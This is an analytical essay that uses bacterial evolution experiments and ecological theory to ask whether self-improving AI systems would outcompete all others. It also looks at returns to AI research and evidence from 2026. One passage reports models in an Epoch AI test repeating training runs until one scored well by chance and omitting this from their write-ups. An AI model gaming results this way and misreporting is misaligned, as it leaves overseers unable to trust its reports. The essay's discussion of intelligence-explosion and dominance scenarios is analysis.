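Wiser (2015) found the same power law in both the simplest and the most complex environments of Avida, the platform for self-copying programs, so the pattern may be common wherever improvements come from blind mutation and selection under fixed conditions. AI researchers, however, don't search for improvements blindly, and their results can change how fast they search.

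### Research that speeds up research

Fitter bacteria in Lenski's flasks do not evolve any faster, because the daily transfer limits them to about 6.7 generations a day. An AI system that gets better at AI research, however, could find the next improvement sooner. Whether this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements depends on the returns to research, a number researchers call *r*.

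Software efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. The parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The time that each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

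2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

This factor is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 months | 186 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 44 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 20 months |
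| 2 | 1.5 months | 17 months |

With *r* at 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible, so some limit must stop it first. With *r* at 0.5, efficiency still rises forever, but ever more slowly. Measured in a similar way, the bacterial power law has an *r* of about 0.1, because each doubling of the number of generations yields about a tenth of a doubling in fitness. Fitness and software efficiency are too different to compare directly, but an *r* that low would make any feedback fade quickly.

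Ideas can keep getting harder to find even when *r* is high, as the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed in 2020. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 5. Across the whole US economy, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years, and the economy's productivity grew too slowly for a comparable figure to be anywhere near 5.

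### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that *r* is probably above 1. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, a compromise between evidence that the training of language models became twice as efficient every eight months and evidence that the price of running them halved every 3.6 months. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of human researchers.

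A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. The follow-up says that both papers draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so their conclusions are not independent.

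Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI are more doubtful. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they give estimates for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models. The central estimates based on counts of published papers are above 1, but their ranges run from well below 1 to well above it.

Their other method uses figures from OpenAI after November 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff numbers about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. They give compute two thirds of the weight in research input and staff one third. In natural logarithms, input then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1, so *r* is about 0.96. The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. If efficiency had grown sixfold a year, *r* would be about 1.6.

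The larger difficulty is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments. If automation multiplies the researchers but not the chips, total research input grows more slowly than the number of researchers. In the simplest economic model, with compute's share at two thirds, *r* is multiplied by one third, so 0.96 becomes 0.32 and 1.6 becomes about 0.5. Progress would accelerate only if the original *r* were above 3.

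Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four leading developers between 2014 and 2024 to study how far thinking can replace compute, but the two versions of their economic model gave conflicting answers.

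Several other problems could push the estimates either way. Counts of papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision research. Figures from the leading companies leave out academic input, which probably grew more slowly, so including it might raise the estimate of *r*. But Ho and Whitfill also point out that the standard model places no limit on how much research can happen at once. It predicts that enough researchers could make enormous progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

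Better data may account for much of what is counted as software progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, only about a third of the doublings in efficiency came from the models and methods. An agent that redesigned only its own algorithms would therefore get much lower returns than the combined gain suggests, though AI systems can also help to select and write data. The experiments were small and covered only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

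None of these estimates shows when returns will run out, and in parts of computer science returns have already run out. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many kinds of algorithm in which nearly half had barely become more efficient on very large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year on average. AI software has so far improved at a rate much closer to that of the second group. An estimate of *r* based on this period may hold for the next few doublings but not for the twentieth.

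### Evidence from late 2026

More recent evidence comes from developers that already use AI heavily in their research. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted some of the details. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

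A speed-up alone doesn't show whether progress will compound, because that depends on *r*. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and AI tools suddenly triple the amount of research a company does. Progress triples immediately, then slows again as ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore divides the feedback into three stages: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable AI.

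Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than expected, because about two years' worth of capability improvement produced a large increase in useful labour. The second stage is only slightly stronger. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third stage looks a bit stronger, since some of the faster progress seems to have come from research getting easier. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way".

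*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, suggests a less dramatic explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If feedback from AI research were responsible, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that reasoning models drove the acceleration in three of the four capability measures it studied. If this explanation is right, the speed-up is poor evidence for an *r* above 1.

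OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's code. METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous four years.

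Estimating *r* from this would also require knowing how much research and compute went into each model. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden change has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused compute took effect almost at once. If so, the old trend understates the underlying progress and the new one overstates it. Over the whole period, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate.

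Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement. But the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased Anthropic model from November also had a much lower loss than its predecessors, so a similar fall may be under way elsewhere.

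Loss is also an incomplete measure of what research achieves. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which presents Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly available reasoning models improve about half as fast as usual even when loss stays fixed. Conversely, loss at OpenAI broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*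 (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use long outputs. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss therefore doesn't mean a sevenfold change in *r* or in the usefulness of the models.

Anthropic's disclosures about its compute are perhaps better evidence for a high *r*. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that people often guess too high. If the models needed less compute than people thought, better software must explain more of the improvement, which raises estimates of *r*. But a company may need less compute to train its final models because it has used a lot on experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024. McCandlish's figure therefore makes a high *r* more likely but doesn't rule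 out a compute bottleneck.

The formula for *r* assumes that AI can do all the research, and a test by Epoch AI suggests that in October 2026 it couldn't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15 per cent, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

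Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they included little or nothing about this in their write-ups. People would therefore have to check such work closely, so it would save less labour. The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but they still didn't fully match it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because a published method is one of the few ideas that worked, and many human teams with the same budget would also have found nothing. The result also covers only one technique. It is consistent with METR's finding if AI now speeds up coding and experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas. In that case the feedback is real but incomplete, and its current strength may not predict its strength under full automation.

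In a July note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) calls the effect of greater capability on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its model. Shortages of data, compute or experiments could cause an acceleration to die out, but METR doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The later findings make a prolonged acceleration more likely than it seemed in July, but *r*, after allowing for compute, could still plausibly be above or below 1.

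### When small gains decide the winner

Even if returns shrink quickly, competition may force everyone to keep improving, because fitness is relative and a small lead can be enough. In biology this is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. Leigh Van Valen proposed it in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) to explain why, in the fossil record of a group such as the mammals, long-established families and genera seemed about as likely to die out as new ones. Van Valen suggested that each species keeps adapting but becomes no safer, because its competitors, predators and parasites keep adapting too.

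This is a strong argument that diminishing returns won't end the competition. Suppose one lineage in a flask stopped improving at generation 50,000 while a rival kept improving along the power law. By generation 60,000 the rival would be only about 2 per cent fitter. That lead alone would take it from one cell in a thousand to 999 in a thousand in about 1,050 generations, or five months.

However, this argument supports the moderate claim better than the strong one. In Van Valen's pattern, all competitors keep improving and none gets ahead, so each must constantly improve to survive, but doing so doesn't make any of them the sole winner.

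The example of the rival in the flask also assumes that improving carries no fitness penalty. If staying on the curve instead lowered the rival's fitness by 1 per cent, as a high mutation rate does, its gains would take about 5,100 generations to make up the loss. By then its numbers would have fallen about 40-million-fold relative to the lineage that had stopped, and in most flasks it would be extinct. Early in the experiment, a few hundred generations could bring a gain of several per cent, more than enough to offset the same loss.

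A standard economic model of contests, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, gives a more general answer. Suppose two equally efficient developers compete for a market of fixed size. Quality is proportional to research spending raised to the power *s*, which is small when returns diminish quickly. Customers divide between the developers in proportion to quality raised to the power *k*, which is large when they strongly prefer the better product. When neither developer can gain by changing its budget, each spends a share of its revenue equal to

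*sk*/2,

provided that *sk* is no more than 2.

If *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, each developer spends a quarter of its revenue on research. If *k* rises to 3, each spends three quarters, although the returns to research are the same as before. Each also spends three quarters if *s* is only 0.1 but *k* is 15. The moderate claim therefore holds in this model whenever *sk* is above 1. Neither developer gains on the other by spending this much. They would still divide the customers equally if both cut their research by half, but whichever cut first would lose customers.

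Small gains are most likely to decide the outcome where one side's success is the other's failure, as in high-speed trading or the attack and defence of computer systems. A slightly slower trading program may get none of the profitable trades. In such contests *k* is high and may stay high however good the competitors become.

In many other markets, *k* falls once products are good enough. Pocket calculators all give the right answer, so people buy them on price, and a manufacturer that spent half its revenue on improving their arithmetic would soon fail. The same could happen to AI services for tasks such as routine translation. If two companies have the same running expenses and neither makes a profit, one that spends half its revenue on research has to charge twice as much as one that does no research. It keeps its customers only if they will pay double for a better product, and the difference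 in quality gets smaller as returns shrink.

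## Why different strategies survive side by side

A developer that wins on quality and one that wins on price can both stay in business if enough customers care most about quality and enough care most about price. If the strong claim is true, this coexistence must be temporary, because one design must win everywhere. Ecologists have worked out when different competitors can coexist and when one eventually takes over.

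### Competitive exclusion

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist forever under constant conditions. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause gave the classic demonstration in the 1930s with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Each thrived alone on a diet of bacteria, but when Gause grew them together, one died out.

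Suppose type A needs 2 milligrams of food per litre of water to maintain its numbers, and type B needs 3. Both multiply while food is plentiful, and deplete it. At 3 milligrams per litre B stops growing, but A keeps growing until only 2 milligrams are left. B can't replace its losses at that level, so it dies out. This happens even if B grows faster when food is plentiful, because the winner is the type that can maintain its numbers on the least food.

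With more kinds of resources, more types can survive. In a steady state, every surviving type must exactly replace its losses, which gives one equation per type, with the resource levels as the unknowns. One resource level can satisfy two different equations only by coincidence, but two levels can satisfy both, so two resources can support two types.

The number of resources sets only an upper limit on how many species can coexist. *Effect of resource dynamics on species packing in diverse ecosystems* (2019) calculates that species typically fill half of the available niches when resources arrive from outside at a fixed rate, but can fill all of them when the resources renew themselves, as grass does. Trade-offs in metabolism allow more species to coexist.

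### Recovering when rare

Two types coexist reliably only if each can recover when it becomes rare. As an invented example, suppose a habitat supplies two foods, and each food supports half of the next generation. Type 1 is three times as good as type 2 at getting the first food, and type 2 is three times as good at getting the second. If type 1 makes up a share *p* of the population, its numbers multiply in each generation by

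½ × [3/(1 + 2*p*) + 1/(3 − 2*p*)].

| Type 1's share of the population | Growth factor of type 1 | Growth factor of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.64 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.64 |

The rare type recovers because it has little competition for the food it is good at getting. From any starting point, the population returns to an even split.

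This protection has a limit. Suppose type 1 becomes better at getting both foods by the same percentage. Type 2 can still recover from rarity if the improvement is below 67 per cent, but it dies out if the improvement is larger. If each type were only 10 per cent better than the other at its own food, an improvement of half a per cent would be enough to eliminate type 2. The more competitors differ in their strengths, the larger the gap in overall quality can be before one dies out.

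Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that rate, type 1 would pass the 67 per cent mark in less than five months if type 2 stood still. A niche like this can save a competitor that roughly keeps up, but not one that stops improving for long.

### Bacteria that split into several types

Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano tested the role of the environment in *Adaptive Radiation in a Heterogeneous Environment* (1998), using *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the species that later evolved the mutation-prone gene. In still flasks, there was more oxygen near the surface than below. Within days, the uniform starting population had produced several types, including the mat-building "wrinkly" form and a "smooth" form that lived in the broth. Each of these two forms could invade a population of the other when it was rare.

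When Rainey and Travisano grew bacteria in shaken flasks, where conditions were the same throughout, the bacteria did not diversify. When they moved a diverse population into shaken flasks, it lost its diversity. The review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* attributes the coexistence of different types to trade-offs between niches.

Howells, Sezmis and colleagues (2025) found in *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* that wrinkly and smooth types evolved again and persisted for the full eight weeks of their experiment. *E. coli* grown alone also split into two types, with large and small colonies. The small-colony type never appeared when *E. coli* shared its tubes with *Pseudomonas*, possibly because *Pseudomonas* had already taken the resources that would have supported it.

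Different types of bacteria should have struggled to coexist in Lenski's flasks. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that he chose a single limiting sugar to leave few opportunities for coexistence. He also kept the bacteria at low density so that their waste products would not build up and become a second food.

The bacteria diversified anyway. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from all 12 populations every 500 generations, up to generation 60,000. According to the Russian science site Vechnaya Molodost (2017), at least nine populations split into groups that lived side by side while each continued to evolve. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* notes that some of these groups coexisted for over 10,000 generations. Nearly equal fitness alone can't explain coexistence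 for that long, so the groups were probably using different resources or affecting each other in some other way.

*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains how two types of *E. coli*, called L and S, had coexisted in one population for more than 14,000 generations, or nearly six years. L grows about 20 per cent faster on the sugar, but to do so it has to release acetate, a waste product that *E. coli* can also eat. Fast growth on sugar also makes a cell slow to switch to acetate. When the sugar runs out each day, S switches first and eats the acetate L has released, so S gets more acetate when there is more L.

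Mukherjee and colleagues mixed L and S at ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and all the mixtures settled into stable coexistence within days. They then removed the conditions that made coexistence possible in two ways, and L died out both times. In one experiment they added a large amount of acetate each day, so S no longer needed L. In the other they replaced the sugar with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate.

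They also simulated evolution under the two trade-offs, letting a third type enter the population only if it eliminated one of the other two. All 10,000 runs, with different starting points, ended with the same pair of growth rates. A type that grew fast without releasing acetate, or that switched to acetate without delay, would have displaced both L and S, but none had appeared after thousands of generations of evolution.

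Another of Lenski's populations made the largest single advance of the experiment when some of its cells evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. The cells without this ability became a minority but persisted for over 10,000 generations before they died out. Lenski's group tried to find out why they died out by restarting 40 populations from two earlier points, but the extinction never happened again. Lenski suspects that an accident caused it, such as impure water or soap left in a flask.

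Coexistence can also end because one type improves more than the other. In another population, two types lived together for more than 6,000 generations until one had accumulated enough beneficial mutations to drive out the other. The two-food example predicts this outcome when a general advantage grows too large. Lenski adds that the effects of frequency dependence within a population are usually small compared with the total improvement since 1988.

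Not every population splits into coexisting groups. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions how general stable coexistence is. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found no lasting split in several kinds of microbe over roughly 3,000 generations, though it notes that new groups in Lenski's experiment took about 16,000 generations to emerge on average.

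Together, the experiments count against the assumption that one type must win in a simple environment. They give less support to the idea that agents that don't improve can survive, since L and S both kept evolving throughout. Several self-improvers could coexist in the same way.

### The paradox of the plankton

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson raised the problem on a much larger scale in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961). Dozens of species of plant plankton live in the same well-mixed surface water, where they compete for light and a few nutrients. Under competitive exclusion, a few species should have eliminated the rest.

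Hutchinson suggested that the competition never finishes. If one species can exclude another much faster than the environment changes, the best competitor wins. If exclusion is much slower, the species compete under the whole range of conditions, and the one that does best overall should still win. If the two take about the same time, conditions shift from favouring one species to favouring another before either has won. Plankton might need weeks or months to exclude a competitor, and the seasons change about as fast.

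Changing conditions alone usually only delay exclusion, however. Suppose type A triples relative to type B in every warm year and halves relative to B in every cold year. If warm and cold years are equally common, A gains 50 per cent every two years and eventually displaces B. Lasting coexistence requires something that helps whichever type is rare. Many plants' seeds, for example, survive in the soil through bad years. A rare type can then multiply quickly in a good year, when it has few competitors of its own kind, and lose little in a bad one. Ecologists call this the storage effect. An AI model might survive unfavourable periods similarly, since its weights can stay on a disk until someone has a use for them.

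*Complex Ecotype Dynamics Evolve in Response to Fluctuating Resources* compared *E. coli* populations fed every day with populations fed only every ten days, which starved for long periods between feedings. After 900 days, populations on the ten-day cycle contained types that had coexisted for a long time. Daily feeding in the same kind of tube also tends to produce coexisting types, so the long famines alone did not cause the diversity, but they did not destroy it either.

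### Millidge's argument against a single winner

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied this biology to AI in a keynote at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. He was responding to a fear popularised by the writer Scott Alexander, that competition among vast numbers of AIs would eliminate every value that doesn't help an AI win, leaving only identical maximisers of power and resources. Millidge replies that plankton already live under extreme competition in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no "uber-plankton" has replaced the others.

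Millidge gives four reasons why no organism evolves to outcompete all others. Improvements bring diminishing returns, so no organism pulls ahead indefinitely. Each organism has a finite energy budget and can't be best at everything, which is the reasoning behind Pareto fronts. Any successful species creates niches for others. And as a species becomes common, others evolve to counter it, which reduces its advantage.

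The first reason, diminishing returns, is the weakest. Millidge thinks runaway self-improvement is unlikely because it needs returns that don't diminish, but the evidence on AI research is still consistent with returns high enough for progress to accelerate. Even if returns do diminish, a 2 per cent lead is enough to eliminate a competitor in the same niche.

The second argument is sound for a given budget. But unlike an animal, which can't enlarge its metabolism, a successful AI developer can buy more chips and use them to enter several markets at once.

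The evidence for niche creation is much better. S feeds on acetate that is present only because L releases it. *Can You Sequence Ecology?* describes ten *E. coli* populations that received both sugar and acetate, all of which split into slow and fast switchers. Whether fast switchers emerged depended on whether slow switchers had already evolved. A powerful AI model could similarly create work for cheap models, such as sorting requests so that only the hard ones reach the powerful model.

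Frequency dependence can favor either rare types or common ones. Attackers gain most from studying the most common software, so an unusual system may be safer. But developers write more programs for a popular operating system, and those programs attract more users, so a rare system can fail even if it is equally good. If AI models also benefit from being popular, for instance through data from their users, the market could end up with fewer types than the biology suggests.

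The plankton are also weaker evidence than Millidge implies, because the ocean contains more niches than it seems to. Light fades with depth, nutrients vary from place to place, and viruses spread most easily through whichever species is common. But Lenski's flasks also contained a niche he had tried to exclude, so people may underestimate how many niches an AI economy has.

Millidge recognises that the argument depends on a rough balance of power. An AI stronger than any single rival might still have to bargain with a coalition of them, but one stronger than all the others combined would not. Millidge also says that AIs might merge instead of trading or competing. Bacteria have no equivalent option. Merging could reduce the number of types without any of them losing a contest.

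### Intelligence as fitness across niches

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a reason why this biological pattern might not apply to intelligence. The essay describes intelligence as "adaptation to adaptation itself" and therefore "fitness across niches". An agent with enough of it could enter any niche and learn to do what the local specialist does. Better types would eventually displace those that merely repeat themselves.

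The two-food example shows how a generalist could take over both niches without being the best in either. Types 1 and 2 are specialists that each score 3 on their own food and 1 on the other. Now add a generalist that scores 2.2 on both. When the two specialists are equally common, the average score on each food is 2, so the generalist gains 10 per cent per generation and spreads. Once it has taken over, neither specialist can return, because each would shrink by about 9 per cent per generation. Each specialist is still 36 per cent better at its own food, but the generalist wins because, compared with either specialist, it gains more on one food than it loses on the other.

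*Eco-evolutionary dynamics lead to functionally robust and redundant communities* (Fant, Macocco and Grilli, 2026) studied the same question in simulated microbes with between 5 and 25 resources. Each additional resource a strain can use raises its maintenance requirements, so generalists are less efficient than specialists. The simulations settle into a predictable division of roles in which every strain uses the most abundant resources, and the share of strains using each scarcer resource is proportional to its supply. The larger this increase in maintenance requirements, the fewer resources are used by every strain.

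Strains in the model also differ in overall quality. Typical differences of 1 per cent hardly affect the division of roles. Differences of around 10 per cent disrupt it, and at around 60 per cent it breaks down, and the resources the community uses then depend mostly on what the best strains happen to prefer. Fant and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how large these differences are relative to what a strain gives up by being versatile. For AI, this means specialists are safe only while a general system's lead in quality is small compared with what it gives up by being general.

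People are the strongest real example of a generalist taking over. About two thirds of large land mammal genera disappeared during the past 50,000 years. Many of these losses followed the arrival of people, though climate change probably contributed. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that people make up about 36 per cent of total mammal mass, livestock about 60 per cent and wild mammals about 4 per cent.

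People did this without becoming better than other animals at those animals' specialities. A person can't live on grass, so farmers took over the grasslands by replacing wild grazers with cattle. Cattle are specialists, and they are numerous because people find them useful. Other species survive because people can't remove them or have no reason to. Bacteria still outweigh people more than a thousandfold, and rats thrive in cities.

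If self-improving AIs followed the human pattern, they might control most niches while simple systems occupied many of them. The strong claim that only self-improvers survive would then be false as stated, and the other agents might be far more numerous. Its supporters could reasonably reply that control is what matters, since cattle survive but are no threat to farmers. But people became dominant while caring about many things other than their own intelligence.

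The drawbacks of generality arise differently in software than in organisms that eat several foods. A microbe can absorb two foods at once, but a chip answering a legal question can't translate a letter at the same time. A general model saves money mainly in training, because its developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many markets.

Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train, split equally among 100 markets at $10 million each, and one cent per request to run. A specialised model for a single market costs $50 million to train but only a fifth of a cent per request. If the market has a billion requests a year, the general model costs $20 million there in the first year and the specialised model $52 million. With 20 billion requests, the general model costs $210 million and the specialised model $90 million. The specialised model is cheaper in the first year if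 the market has more than 5 billion requests.

In this example, the general model serves the small markets, even though it costs more per request, and specialists serve the large, routine ones. If developers could train the specialist for $5 million by imitating leading models, it would be cheaper in markets of every size. The example assumes that both models answer equally well, but the general model could still keep the customers who need its extra ability.

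### Cheap and expensive AI models

The AI market currently supports several kinds of model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, compete with closed models, which customers can reach only through their developers. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that closed models cost on average about six times as much as open ones but handled around 80 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Many customers evidently paid far more for a modest advantage, while a substantial minority chose the cheaper open models. However, OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers, and its figures exclude people who run open models on their own machines.

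Some large companies also use open models in their products. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He described Qwen as good, fast and cheap.

It is harder to say whether these niches are stable. In ecology, a type has a niche if it can sustain itself there and recover when it becomes rare. Some developers of open models don't yet meet the first condition. Z.ai, for example, publishes its weights but was still spending far more than it earned in the first half of 2025. If investors are paying for a company's low prices, its market share shows what customers like but not whether the business can survive. A cheap model can still remain in use after its developer closes, because other companies can run the published weights.

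The market also changes too quickly for one competitor to drive out the rest. A leading model may have only a few months before a successor replaces it. This resembles Hutchinson's middle case, in which conditions change about as fast as one competitor can exclude another. The current variety could therefore shrink if progress slowed and one developer had time to use its advantage.

The role of the cheap model seems more secure than any company's hold on it. Larger models generally need more computing power per request, and many tasks don't benefit from the extra capability. As long as both remain true, someone can make money by offering a less capable model at a lower price. The models in that role may change every few months, much as strains in Fant and colleagues' simulations replace one another while the division of roles stays the same.

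But a single developer can fill several roles, and the leading companies already sell smaller models alongside their best ones. If one company displaced all the others, it might still sell a cheap model, a fast model and a very capable model. These would have different designs but share an owner and perhaps much of their training. The variety on sale is therefore reasonable evidence that no single design will serve every purpose, but much weaker evidence that several independent developers will survive.

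## Copying improvements instead of making them

A developer that sells a cheap model can often copy the methods behind it from a leading developer within months instead of inventing them. This is a problem for the strong claim, because a self-improver gains on its rivals only while they lack its improvements. Biologists and anthropologists have studied the choice between finding things out and copying others, but software differs from organisms in two ways that affect the result.

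### Paying once for every copy

Self-improving AI systems have an advantage over animals because their improvements can be copied. An animal such as a large-brained guppy has to grow and feed its own brain and learn most of what it knows for itself. A developer trains a model once, and every copy starts with the results of that training.

Suppose an improvement costs $100 million to develop, and each copy then needs $500 more computing power a year.

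| Copies running | Development cost per copy | Extra running cost per copy in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $500 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 10 million | $10 | $500 |

A type with many copies can therefore afford research that would ruin a type with few. But the running cost per copy doesn't fall as the number of copies grows. At ten million copies, the total is $5 billion a year, 50 times the cost of the research, and each copy still has to earn an extra $500 a year to justify it. In that respect, a large model is in much the same position as a guppy, unless the improvement makes the model cheaper to run.

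### Taking a working part from a rival

The other difference can hurt self-improvers. An animal inherits its genes from its parents and can't copy a competitor's better eyes, but a developer can add a rival's method to its own software.

In the comeback example from the first section, research lowered the self-improver's growth factor by 0.10 at the start but raised it by 0.005 every generation, and the self-improver won because its rival never improved. If the rival can instead copy each improvement five generations late, without lowering its own growth factor, the self-improver's lead in quality adds only 0.025 to its growth factor. Research still lowers that factor by 0.10, so the copier grows faster forever. The self-improver outgrows the copier in the long run only if copying takes more than 20 generations.

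Bacteria inherit genes from their parents, but they also pass one another plasmids, small pieces of DNA that often carry antibiotic resistance. A plasmid can slow its new host's growth, but *The plasmid-host fitness landscape* (Abdulqadir, 2026) reports that this burden depends on the host. One plasmid burdened one laboratory strain of *E. coli* but had no noticeable effect on another. A single mutation can often remove the burden.

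Software parts probably vary in the same way. A training method that works well in one company's system may do nothing in another's until someone adjusts it, much as the *spoT* mutation helped only one of the two lineages that Woods and colleagues tested. Copying an improvement therefore usually takes some work, but it can still take far less than inventing one.

### Rogers's model of innovators and copiers

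In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a population in which some members innovate and others copy. The environment has two possible states, each of which calls for a different behaviour. The right behaviour raises an individual's fitness by *b*, and the wrong one lowers it by *b*. In each generation there is a probability *u* that something disturbs the environment, after which both states are equally likely.

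Innovators study the environment and always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit. Their gain is

*b*(1 − *c*),

whatever the others do.

A copier imitates a random member of the previous generation. Let *p* be the share of copiers. With probability 1 − *p* the copier imitates an innovator, and the information is one generation old. With probability *p*(1 − *p*) it imitates a copier who had imitated an innovator, and the information is two generations old, and so on. Information from *t* generations ago is still reliable with probability (1 − *u*)^*t*. If a disturbance has occurred since, the behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right and is worth nothing on average. Adding up all the possibilities gives the copier's gain:

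*b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

Suppose that *b* is 1, innovation uses up half the benefit, and the chance of a disturbance is 10 per cent per generation.

| Share of copiers | Copier's gain | Innovator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Almost all | Near 0 | 0.50 |

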